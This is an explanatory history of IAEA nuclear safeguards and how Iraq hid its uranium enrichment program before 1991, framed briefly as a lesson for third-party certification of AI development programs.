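# False assurance from Iraq's clean nuclear safeguards record before 1991, and its lessons for certifying AI programs

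## What nuclear inspectors were asked to check before 1991

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Until 1991, the IAEA reported to its member states that Iraq could account for the nuclear material it had declared. During those years, Iraq was also running a large secret program to enrich uranium. The reports covered only declared material, so anyone who took them to mean that Iraq had no other material or plants was assuming something the inspectors had not checked.

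A certifier of AI programs, a third party that tells others whether a program keeps to agreed limits, would face a similar problem. It could examine everything the developer showed it and still not know what else the developer was running. In Iraq, the problem began with the inspectors' instructions, which governments settled between 1968 and 1971.

### The treaty and the standard agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It defines the nuclear-weapon states as the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In return, these states keep the right to civil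 nuclear energy and a share in the trade in equipment and know-how (Article IV), and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI) (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). By the end of 1982 the treaty had 118 non-nuclear-weapon members, 39 of which had significant nuclear activities, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983).

Older safeguards covered individual plants and shipments, so a state could lawfully run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. The NPT called for wider coverage, and in April 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, approved a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that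 safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state, which in practice means its uranium, thorium and plutonium. The aim, stated in paragraph 28, is to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of this material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection.

### From declaration to balanced books

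The state first sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material that falls under safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the state's agreement takes effect (paragraph 62), and it does not cover material still in mines and ore-processing works (paragraph 33). The state also describes the design of each plant, including its location, capacity, layout, and how material flows through it.

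The IAEA uses these designs to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where everything that enters and leaves can be measured. It then picks "strategic points", where inspectors will take measurements and install their equipment. The IAEA and the state list these points in a detailed annex to the agreement.

Inspectors then visit the plant. They compare its records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA, count items, take samples, make independent measurements and check that the operator's instruments are accurate. The precision of these checks depends on the plant. The IAEA explained in 1983 that inspectors at a typical research reactor counted fuel assemblies and aimed to notice if a single one was missing. Each assembly held at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235).

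Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and the camera film shows whether anyone has moved fuel. The early equipment was primitive. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from PNNL, a United States government laboratory, an IAEA inspector who joined in 1972 recalled that on early trips to India and Pakistan (neither of them an NPT member), inspectors developed surveillance film in the toilet because it was the only place dark enough.

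Last comes the bookkeeping. For each material balance area the inspectors compare what the books show with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock as measured

A hypothetical fuel plant might start the year with 100 kg of uranium, receive 40 kg and ship 50 kg, so its books would show 90 kg. If inspectors measure 89.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, which is no cause for alarm if the measurements are accurate to within 0.5 kg. Losses are harder to detect at large plants, because an error of half a percent on ten tonnes is 50 kg. The IAEA conceded in the 1983 booklet that at some plants it could not aim to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material.

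Paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153 defines the technical conclusion of the inspectors' work as a statement, for each material balance area, of the amount of material unaccounted for over a given period and the limits of accuracy. Each figure applies to a known room or building. Hans Grümm, a former head of the safeguards department, aptly described the IAEA's role as that of an "impartial international auditor".

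### How much material, and how soon

To decide how large a loss of nuclear material should matter when planning inspections, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, the amount in about 31 kg of uranium enriched to 80%. Both figures are higher than the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction because they allow for material lost in manufacturing a bomb. The IAEA was already using them in 1983, when it called its detection goals provisional and said the goals reflected policy as well as physics.

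The other planning figure is time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon, and calls this the conversion time:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or HEU, fresh mixed fuel, scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
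| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that the time within which inspectors should detect a loss should roughly match the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. This timeliness goal determines how often inspectors visit, so a store of HEU metal needs far more frequent checks than a store of natural uranium. The estimates of conversion time are cautious in that they assume the state already has the workshops to shape the metal, has practised the process, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. But the time is counted from when material leaves a declared store, so the goal sets no deadline for detecting material that was never in one.

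Sampling has the same limit. Inspectors rarely measure every item, so they choose a sample large enough to give a reasonable detection probability, the chance of noticing a violation if there is one. Suppose a store holds 100 cans and the operator has emptied 10 of them. An inspector who opens 20 cans at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. That figure covers only the cans on the operator's list. If the operator keeps other cans in a shed across the road, the inspector would not find them even by opening every can in the store.

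Obtaining highly enriched uranium (HEU) is the hard step for a state that wants a uranium bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically the same, so a plant must separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually over many stages. In 1955 the nuclear powers declassified most of their civil nuclear technology and kept only enrichment secret.

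### Correctness and completeness

Safeguards specialists distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration, meaning whether what it declared is true, and its completeness, meaning whether it declared everything it was obliged to declare. For example, if a taxpayer reports the right balance for one bank account but omits a second, the tax return is correct but incomplete. The tax office can confirm the reported balance with the bank, but checking that account more carefully won't reveal the other one.

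On paper, INFCIRC/153 covered both declared and undeclared material. The obligation in paragraph 2 extends to all material, and the paragraph does not contain the word "declared". David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the IAEA, insisted in the *IAEA Bulletin* (1997) that the document was not limited to declared material. Fischer was writing after the reforms of the 1990s, when this reading had been accepted, but the IAEA had taken a similar position before Iraq made the matter urgent. Its 1983 booklet listed a state's failure to report material or plants as one reason the Director General might have to tell the Board that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted.

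The IAEA also had a legal way to seek access to places the state had not listed. Under paragraph 73, it may make a special inspection if it considers the information it has from the state, including what it learned on routine visits, inadequate for it to do its job. Under paragraph 77, the two sides must then consult at once, and the IAEA may obtain access to further locations "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. Under paragraph 18, where action is "essential and urgent", the Board can call on the state to act without waiting for the dispute to be resolved.

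The everyday rules of access were much narrower. While checking the initial report, inspectors could go wherever that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicated nuclear material. Once the strategic points were settled, routine inspections covered only those points and the plant's records (paragraph 76). A former inspector told PNNL that this meant four places at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, which had hundreds of buildings.

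Until 1992, a state could also lawfully build most of an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA, because it had to send preliminary design information only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into the plant. According to the 1983 booklet, the IAEA's right to inspect a plant that was said to contain no nuclear material was "somewhat unclear".

Special inspections could have narrowed the gap between the obligation and inspectors' access, but the IAEA hardly used them. Apart from rare cases when a state asked for one, it did not invoke the power until it confronted North Korea in 1993, according to Scheinman (2005), in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*. Scheinman explains that no earlier situation had required it, because inspectors and states settled anomalies between themselves. That is true of the anomalies inspectors saw, but paragraph 73 requires the IAEA to have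 some reason to think its information is inadequate, and visits to declared points were unlikely to give it a reason to look elsewhere.

### Why inspectors stayed at the declared points

Concerns about sovereignty partly explain the limits on what inspectors were asked to check. Before 1945 hardly any state had voluntarily let foreign officials inspect its most advanced laboratories, and many of the governments now asked to do so had only recently become independent. Fischer attended the 1956 conference on the IAEA's founding statute, where the United States had arranged for Thailand to propose that states might volunteer their own plants for inspection. Most of those present thought this naive. Fischer remembered the mood as "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" INFCIRC/153 still reflects this reluctance, since it lets a state reject any inspector the IAEA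 proposes and have its own officials accompany the inspectors.

The tightest limits came from rich industrial countries without nuclear weapons. They were about to accept inspections that their competitors in the reactor trade, the nuclear-weapon states, could refuse. According to Scheinman, they wanted to protect commercial secrets, cap the number of visits and leave the inspectorate as little discretion as possible. They largely succeeded. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can have a separate accounting zone drawn around a commercially sensitive process step.

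Cost also limited inspections. Paragraph 78 keeps the number and length of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and the next two paragraphs set ceilings. The ceiling for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year, one sixth of a 300-day "man-year". For larger plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, it is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, or 450 if that is greater, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this unit is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 80% counts as 0.64. A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. At 80% enrichment, such a site could hold up to 7.8 kg of uranium, a quarter of a significant quantity.

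These limits reflected an expectation that treaty members would keep their word. The negotiators had mainly industrial democracies in mind, and nobody thought these countries likely to sign and then cheat. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that its verification would normally demonstrate compliance. Another 1997 *IAEA Bulletin* article reported that some governments went further and held that the agency's job was to verify what states declared, not to go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material.

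The drafters knew that a state might build a secret plant. Fischer and other officials had speculated about it in the 1960s. They thought finding one was a job for national intelligence services, whose discoveries would then prompt a special inspection. This arrangement was weak because governments were also sensitive about the IAEA using information that had not come from the inspected state. Meanwhile, experts argued for years over whether inspectors could keep track of the plutonium in a large German or Japanese reprocessing plant, a preoccupation with unaccounted-for material that Fischer called "mufomania".

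The drafters also expected the accounts to help expose a secret program, because it would sooner or later draw on declared material and leave a discrepancy. Scheinman thinks this was true of North Korea, where inspectors found signs of unreported material from the declared plants. It failed where a state built a separate chain of plants for its weapons program and kept it apart from everything the inspectors saw, as Scheinman says Iraq did.

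## The clean record of Iraq, 1969 to 1990

Iraq ratified the NPT on 29 October 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 29 February 1972. Its safeguards record stayed clean from then until 1990. Iraq and other governments cited this record as evidence about the country's whole nuclear program, although inspectors had seen only part of one site.

### Four places at Tuwaitha

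Inspectors normally went twice a year to the Tuwaitha site, south of Baghdad, where they visited two research reactors (the IRT-5000, which ran on Soviet fuel, and the small French-supplied Tamuz-2), a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store. These areas made up "not much more than a quarter of the site", according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The press had speculated for years about what went on in the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information.

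Iraq always knew when the inspectors were coming and where they would go, and its officials escorted them closely. In the 1980s, Iraq also built an earth bank at least 30 metres high around the whole Tuwaitha complex to protect it from air attack. Former inspectors told PNNL that the bank hid a large development area from inspectors, and that every part of Iraq's secret weapons program had begun at Tuwaitha.

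### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Tamuz-1, a 40-megawatt French-built research reactor in Iraq better known as Osirak, before it had started up. Israel argued that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make material for bombs. Iraq cited its safeguards record in response. *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of hearings held that month, includes the acting US Secretary of State's summary of Iraq's case, which was that inspectors had found no violations and that all the enriched uranium supplied to Iraq was accounted for. The IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, also told the agency's Board that it had inspected the reactors and found no evidence of activity that broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

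Roger Richter disagreed. He was an American inspector in the IAEA section that covered Iraq, and he resigned on 16 June to testify before the committee three days later. He asked the senators to imagine themselves as inspectors on their way to Osirak. Iraq would have to accept them, and only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had worked there since 1976. It would also have several weeks' notice. At the reactor, they would compare the operator's fuel list with France's delivery reports and measure the fresh fuel to check that it was not a dummy. To check the used fuel, they would look into the pool for the blue glow of radioactive fuel.

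Inspectors would not enter the nearby Italian-supplied hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians could extract plutonium, because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there. Their list would also not include about 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that stays outside full safeguards until it is purified.

Richter thought Iraq could use these gaps to make plutonium in four steps:

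1. Turn the yellowcake into uranium metal or oxide without reporting it.
2. Place this uranium in or around the reactor core, where neutrons would convert some of it into plutonium.
3. Take it out before the next inspection, which would need only a few days. Inspectors came about every four months.
4. Extract the plutonium in the hot cells.

The accounts would still balance, because this uranium had never been recorded in them. Richter estimated that Osirak could make 17 to 24 kg of plutonium a year, or two to three significant quantities. He said an inspector would then go home and fill in a standard report, trying to forget having been "party to a very misleading process".

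Hans Gruemm, the IAEA's head of safeguards, replied for the agency in the *IAEA Bulletin* article *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq. He also argued that Iraq could not have made a bomb from the reactor's fuel, because France had delivered only about 12 kg of HEU, less than half a significant quantity. The IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks once more than one significant quantity of fresh fuel was on site.

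Gruemm accepted that Osirak could make one or two significant quantities of plutonium a year, but not that Iraq could hide the production. Operators would have to put 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and more around the core, and inspectors could see such changes by looking into the pool. Automatic cameras would record between visits. The reactor would also use several cores of French fuel a year, and France had to tell the IAEA about deliveries in advance. Gruemm concluded that inspectors would have "quickly detected" either kind of diversion.

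Gruemm's argument was stronger on the reactor itself. Herbert Kouts, head of nuclear energy at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the senators that making plutonium there would take perhaps 100 to 200 kg of enriched uranium over a year, and that nobody could hide imports on that scale. But the fortnightly visits and the cameras were still plans in June 1981, so nobody could know how well they would have worked.

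The reply was weaker on the buildings around the reactor. Gruemm wrote that the hot cells would have come under safeguards as soon as they held nuclear material, but the IAEA relied on Iraq to report that. United States officials, who wrote their own response to Richter and had the IAEA check it, added that failing to report would have violated the treaty. This was true, but a government making plutonium for a bomb would be violating it anyway.

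Gruemm also assumed that any plutonium would have to come from Osirak. Kouts, who generally defended safeguards, told the senators that a country wanting a secret bomb would do better to build its own reactor, using natural uranium and graphite. "I could hide that enterprise," he said. According to Richter, Iraq had asked France for a graphite reactor and France had refused. Both sides argued mostly about whether Iraq could cheat at a known reactor, but Iraq later sought a bomb by enriching uranium in secret plants.

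A statistic in Gruemm's article had the same blind spot. He wrote that the IAEA had found no sign of significant diversion since 1962, and that its safeguards covered about 95% of the nuclear material and plants outside the nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA could calculate that percentage only from the material and plants it knew about.

Some people already doubted that safeguards could show that a country had no weapons program. President Reagan said that month that the NPT "doesn't lend itself to verification", as The Christian Science Monitor's *No more safeguards?* reported. But the Board condemned the raid and said it still had confidence in safeguards. In November 1981, two inspectors returned to Tuwaitha and found all 39 French fuel assemblies, holding about 12.5 kg of HEU. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq was breaking its safeguards agreement.

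### How the IAEA worded its yearly finding

The IAEA published its conclusions for all inspected states together, in a short safeguards statement in its annual report. The wording in the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1990* (1991) is almost the same as in the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1989* (1990). Its main phrases were narrow:

| The IAEA's words | What they meant |
|---|---|
| "did not detect any event" | Inspectors noticed nothing. The IAEA gave no figure for the chance that they would have noticed. |
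| "a significant amount of safeguarded nuclear material" | The finding was about large diversions of material already under safeguards. |
| "considered reasonable to conclude" | This was a judgement, with no stated level of confidence. |
| "under Agency safeguards in 1990" | The conclusion covered one calendar year, and again only safeguarded material. |
| "or was otherwise adequately accounted for" | Some material might no longer be in peaceful use, if the IAEA could explain what had happened to it. |
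| "all the information available to the Agency" | The evidence included inspections and the states' own reports. |

The statement also covered misuse of plants and equipment, but again only those "subject to safeguards". It did not name Iraq, so readers had to infer a finding about Iraq from a conclusion about all the states with IAEA safeguards agreements in force, which numbered 104 at the end of 1990.

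This was a carefully worded statement about declared material. But just below it, in a passage on safeguards coverage, the IAEA wrote that in states with comprehensive agreements "safeguards were applied to all peaceful nuclear activities". That was arguably true, since a secret bomb program is not a peaceful activity. But most readers would have understood it to mean that these states had no nuclear plants outside safeguards, especially as the IAEA went on to say that some states with older agreements did have such plants.

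On the next page, the IAEA was more cautious about treaty members that did not yet have a safeguards agreement in force. It wrote that only two of them had significant nuclear activities, "as far as the Agency is aware". It needed the same qualification for Iraq, because it could not know whether Iraq had told it about everything. The IAEA printed the report in July 1991, the month Iraq admitted working on three methods of enriching uranium.

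A longer confidential document, the Safeguards Implementation Report, lay behind the public statement. David Kay, an American who ran the IAEA's evaluation of its technical assistance, recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000) that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* obtained a classified safeguards report in about 1988 and published a long article based on it. Kay said the report was so technical that it seemed to show nuclear material "being diverted everywhere". Hans Blix, by then the Director General, asked Kay to rewrite the Safeguards Implementation Report so that anyone could read it, and Kay spent about six months on the work.

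Kay had to prevent false alarm, and readers would have learned no more about undeclared plants from a clearer account of the same inspections. In October 1990, a British minister told the House of Lords that the full report was still confidential and that only the summary in the annual report was available, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

### What governments made of the record in 1990

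In January 1990, Iraq had the IAEA circulate a statement marking twenty years since it ratified the NPT. The Iraqi Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1990) recalled that Iraq had been among the first to sign and professed a "profound belief" in the treaty's aims. The statement, which cited no inspection results, presented Iraq as a victim on the side of the inspectors, noting that the UN Security Council had called Israel's 1981 raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It also demanded that Israel put all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

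Two months later, a member of the British Parliament asked what the government knew about Iraq's nuclear capability. According to Hansard, the minister, William Waldegrave, replied that Iraq was obliged to declare all its nuclear facilities and had declared one, at Tuwaitha. Both facts were correct, but Waldegrave had answered a question about Iraq's capability with what Iraq had reported.

Other governments treated the lack of detections as proof that the system worked. In October 1990, Pakistan's delegate told the UN General Assembly that safeguards had shown their reliability "in detecting any diversion of nuclear materials to non-peaceful purposes", and noted with satisfaction that the IAEA had found no anomaly in 1989. A year without anomalies could not show that safeguards were reliable, because the IAEA would have found none whether nobody had cheated or someone had cheated where inspectors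 did not look.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its stock of HEU reactor fuel mattered much more, and inspectors returned that autumn. According to Hansard, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament on 4 December that the IAEA had announced the result on 27 November, and that inspectors had concluded that "all material under safeguards could be accounted for". Iraq was already planning to take the safeguarded fuel for a bomb, but an inventory could show only that the fuel was still there.

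A week later, another member asked Hogg to seek a report from Britain's representative at the IAEA on how reliable the inspection had been. Hogg's full answer, as recorded in Hansard, was "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures."

In his first answer, Hogg had kept the IAEA's qualification, "under safeguards". In his second, he dropped it and expressed confidence in the procedures in general. The inspectors had certified that they could account for the fuel and other material on their list. A listener worried about an Iraqi bomb could easily have understood him to mean that the IAEA had checked Iraq and found nothing wrong.

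In late 1991, after inspectors had uncovered the secret program, the IAEA told the UN General Assembly that safeguards could be expected to reveal a significant diversion from plants under inspection, but that no inspectorate could comb a country's territory "in blind search" of others. United States officials had made much the same point ten years earlier in their response to Richter. The safeguards statements for 1989 and 1990 included no such warning.

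## What Iraq hid and how it was found, 1981 to 1995

In late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq's leaders decided to enrich uranium in secret. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the work, later told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the raid. Albright, who took part in the inspections, puts the cost of the enrichment work at more than $1 billion. Jay Davis, who served on two of the inspection teams, and David Kay, who led three, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole program, including bomb design, was worth $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

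Iraq worked on five methods of enriching uranium. None had produced a useful amount of HEU when allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. But by then the program had spread across the country, and the IAEA's routine inspections had revealed none of it.

### Uninspected buildings and unreported uranium

Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha, which inspectors already visited. They could enter only four places there, and Building 80 was not one of them. From the spring of 1988, machines in that building enriched uranium, producing about 640 grams by the end of 1990 at an average enrichment of 7.2%. Other teams on the site experimented with lasers and chemical methods.

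Iraq also misused a reactor that inspectors visited, the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000. In 1988, according to Albright, a laboratory at Tuwaitha extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium from one of the reactor's used fuel elements. The IAEA had agreed to exempt this element from safeguards. Iraq then secretly made its own fuel from natural uranium, irradiated it in the same reactor and extracted another 2.7 grams. Davis and Kay add that Iraq put the secret fuel into a model fuel bundle meant only for display.

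This was close to the method that Roger Richter had described to the US Senate in 1981. Five grams is only 1/1,600 of a significant quantity, so Iraq gained little besides practice. But IAEA records show that at the agency's 1991 General Conference, Australia's delegate called the involvement of a safeguarded facility a cause for special concern.

The large plants were elsewhere. In 1987, Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to put up the buildings for an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. Iraq intended the plant to produce about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences to mark it as important. Davis and Kay report that inspectors later discovered this was because the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Iraq also buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used.

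Iraq built a copy of Tarmiya further north, at Ash Sharqat, using only Iraqi workers, so no foreign contractor knew about it. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive. A third site, Al Atheer, was for developing the bomb itself.

The program needed far more uranium than Iraq had reported to the IAEA. Thorne puts the unreported natural uranium at nearly 400 tonnes. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq extracted the rest from its own phosphate ore while making fertiliser. Raw uranium concentrate was outside full safeguards, but Iraq had turned some of the uranium into metal and other compounds that it should have declared.

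### Electromagnets and centrifuges

Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses a powerful magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it for more efficient ones and declassified much of the technology.

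The old method had advantages for a country working in secret. Albright lists several that Iraqi scientists identified in 1981: the open literature described it well, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves. Iraq did need help with the magnets' huge iron cores. It ordered them from a European foundry in the name of its State Electric Establishment, in a rough shape chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them in Iraq.

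Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that Jaffar also expected nobody to look for such an outdated method. Davis and Kay write that national intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts did all overlook it, and that some experts still found it hard to believe after inspectors began to find the evidence.

The centrifuge program was much easier to notice from abroad. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, so its parts must be strong and precisely made. Iraq could not make many of these parts, so it bought them. From 1988, German businessmen put Iraq in touch with centrifuge experts, who supplied designs and advice. Iraq also bought special steel, carbon-fibre rotors, machine tools, 300 tons of aluminium tube, and enough magnet parts for the motors of 10,000 centrifuges. Companies in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Japan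 made some of the equipment, though some of them may not have known where it was going.

Jacques Baute, a weapons expert who later joined the IAEA's Iraq team, told PNNL that these purchases left "lots of footprints". He thought the IAEA could have found clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges in public sources in the late 1980s. It could then have asked Iraq about them, but it would still have had no right to search for the plants.

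Inside Iraq, however, the centrifuges were easier to hide. Iraq hoped to make 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year with a thousand of them, and that many would fit in an unremarkable building. By contrast, a single electromagnet weighed more than 50 tons, and the electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation. This difference helps explain why inspectors found the electromagnetic program first, within two months of arriving, although hardly anyone abroad had suspected it. They had been looking for centrifuges from the start, but Iraq hid the true role of its main centrifuge centre, at Rashdiya on the edge of Baghdad, for four years.

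### The plan to use the inspected fuel

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, neither program was close to making enough HEU for a bomb. Iraq's only large stock of HEU was in the reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. In mid-August, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to extract the HEU from this fuel. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the weapons programs, wanted a bomb within six months.

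Iraq planned around the inspection schedule. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had planned to divert the fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990, have the uranium ready for a bomb by April 1991, and then present the world with a finished weapon.

The figures that Iraq later declared, as Albright gives them, covered 175 fuel elements containing 39.5 kg of HEU. About 33 kg of this was uranium-235:

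| Fuel | Elements | Enrichment | Uranium-235 before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, fresh | 1 | 93% | 0.4 kg |
| French, lightly used | 38 | 93% | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet, fresh | 68 | 80% | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet, heavily used | 68 | 80% | 10.8 kg |

Iraqi engineers installed the extraction equipment in shielded rooms at Tuwaitha that France had supplied for handling radioactive material. They tested it without radioactive fuel, and it was ready to process that fuel just before the bombing began on 17 January 1991. They planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the fresh and lightly used fuel, which was the easiest to handle. Processing the whole stock would have taken almost six months.

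Inspectors normally came in April and November, so 15 April is a reasonable assumption for their next visit. If there had been no bombing and the plant had started on 17 January, Iraq would have had 88 days before that visit, enough to process 88 elements. The 39 French elements held 11.4 kg of uranium-235, and 49 of the fresh Soviet elements held another 7.9 kg. Iraq would therefore have processed fuel holding about 19 kg before the inspectors arrived, roughly three-quarters of a significant quantity. If it had used all the fresh fuel before the lightly used French elements, the total would have been about 17 kg.

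This calculation assumes that the plant never broke down or lost any uranium, and that the IAEA made no extra visit. The result also depends on how fast Iraq worked and when it started. An IAEA inspector thought Iraq could have dissolved the fuel faster, although the later steps might still have caused delays. At two elements a day, Iraq would have finished all 175 by 15 April. If it had started on 1 December, soon after the November inspection, and processed one a day, it would have processed fuel containing about 27 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity, by the same date.

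Baute told PNNL that the IAEA visited only twice a year because of its inspection criteria at the time. Visits were probably also infrequent because Iraq's fresh fuel held only about 11 kg of uranium-235. In 1981 the IAEA had planned fortnightly visits only once Iraq had more than a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) in fresh fuel. The used fuel took the total above 25 kg, but it needed less frequent checks because it would take longer to convert for use in a weapon. Even so, conversion would take only one to three months, and about five months passed between a November visit and one in April.

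An April inspection would probably have exposed the diversion, because the inspectors had a list of the fuel elements and could count what was left. But by then Iraq would have taken much of the material, and it could have refused to let the inspectors in.

Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by Kamel's six-month deadline. The IAEA's inspectors concluded that it could not have, though several thought it might have finished one by the end of 1991 or even the middle of the year. Iraqi engineers still had to complete the explosive parts of the design. They also planned to make uranium metal in batches of about 250 grams, which would have wasted so much material that they would have needed far more HEU than the finished bomb contained.

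The bombing destroyed the plant before Iraq had extracted any HEU. Iraq had got as far as cutting the aluminium ends off one fresh French fuel element.

Iraq says it never considered diverting the HEU before it invaded Kuwait. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) gives some support to this account. Iraq's main project for a missile to carry a nuclear warhead was not due to finish until 1993, too late for a bomb made from the reactor fuel. Iraq said it began work on a quicker alternative only in August or September 1990, which fits a plan improvised after the invasion.

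Albright is more suspicious and points to an Iraqi study from September 1987. Its author calculated how quickly Tarmiya could make HEU from 1.7 tonnes of uranium already enriched to 2.5%. Iraq had an almost identical safeguarded stock from Italy, 1.77 tonnes at 2.6%. The author said the numbers had come from someone else and he did not know about the Italian uranium. This is fair evidence that someone was thinking about safeguarded material three years before the invasion, but the study concerned low-enriched uranium, and Iraq never diverted that stock.

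### The inspections of 1991

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. As a condition of the ceasefire, Iraq had to declare all its material and equipment for making nuclear weapons. The IAEA had to inspect these items and destroy them, remove them or make them harmless. The Council also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the same for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA.

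Inspectors could now go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview anyone, demand any document and use any technology. Baute called these "dream conditions" and doubted that any country would accept them unless forced to.

Iraq still tried to hide the program. On 18 April it declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons, although inspectors had been checking its highly enriched uranium fuel for years. A second declaration, on 27 April, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and the centrifuge sites, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of official findings.

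The first team, of 35 people, arrived on 14 May to find the reactor fuel and look for a suspected centrifuge program. Iraqi staff soon showed them the fuel, and Thorne recalls this as a promising start. The staff had moved the used HEU out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. Kay later said the United States had no idea where it was.

The search for a secret program went less well. Iraqi workers had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha, wrecked some of them further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide the evidence. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, told PNNL that inspectors saw huge magnets there, but Iraqi officials said these were for physics experiments unrelated to separating uranium.

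Tarmiya was also empty, but Iraq had not removed its power supply. Officials said the site made electrical transformers. Inspectors found many identical electrical cabinets and far more power than such a factory could need. Davis and Kay count 132 transformers of one megawatt each beside the largest building alone. The team could rule out centrifuges and missiles, but it went home on 22 May without proof of what Tarmiya was for.

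The next clue came partly by luck. Before the inspectors arrived, American analysts had seen satellite images of Iraqis burying large objects near Tuwaitha and assumed they were clearing bomb damage. As the team was leaving, the Iraqis began digging the objects up. Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that one analyst had studied another site during the war and remembered seeing the same odd shapes there.

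At about the same time, an Iraqi defector claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. The inspectors had photographed Tarmiya but could not say what the photographs showed. In Vienna, a veteran of the wartime American program at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recognised the site because he knew the obsolete technology. Perricos remembered him sorting the photographs into two piles and explaining that one showed a large building for the first stage of enrichment and the other a smaller building for the second, the same arrangement he had known at Oak Ridge.

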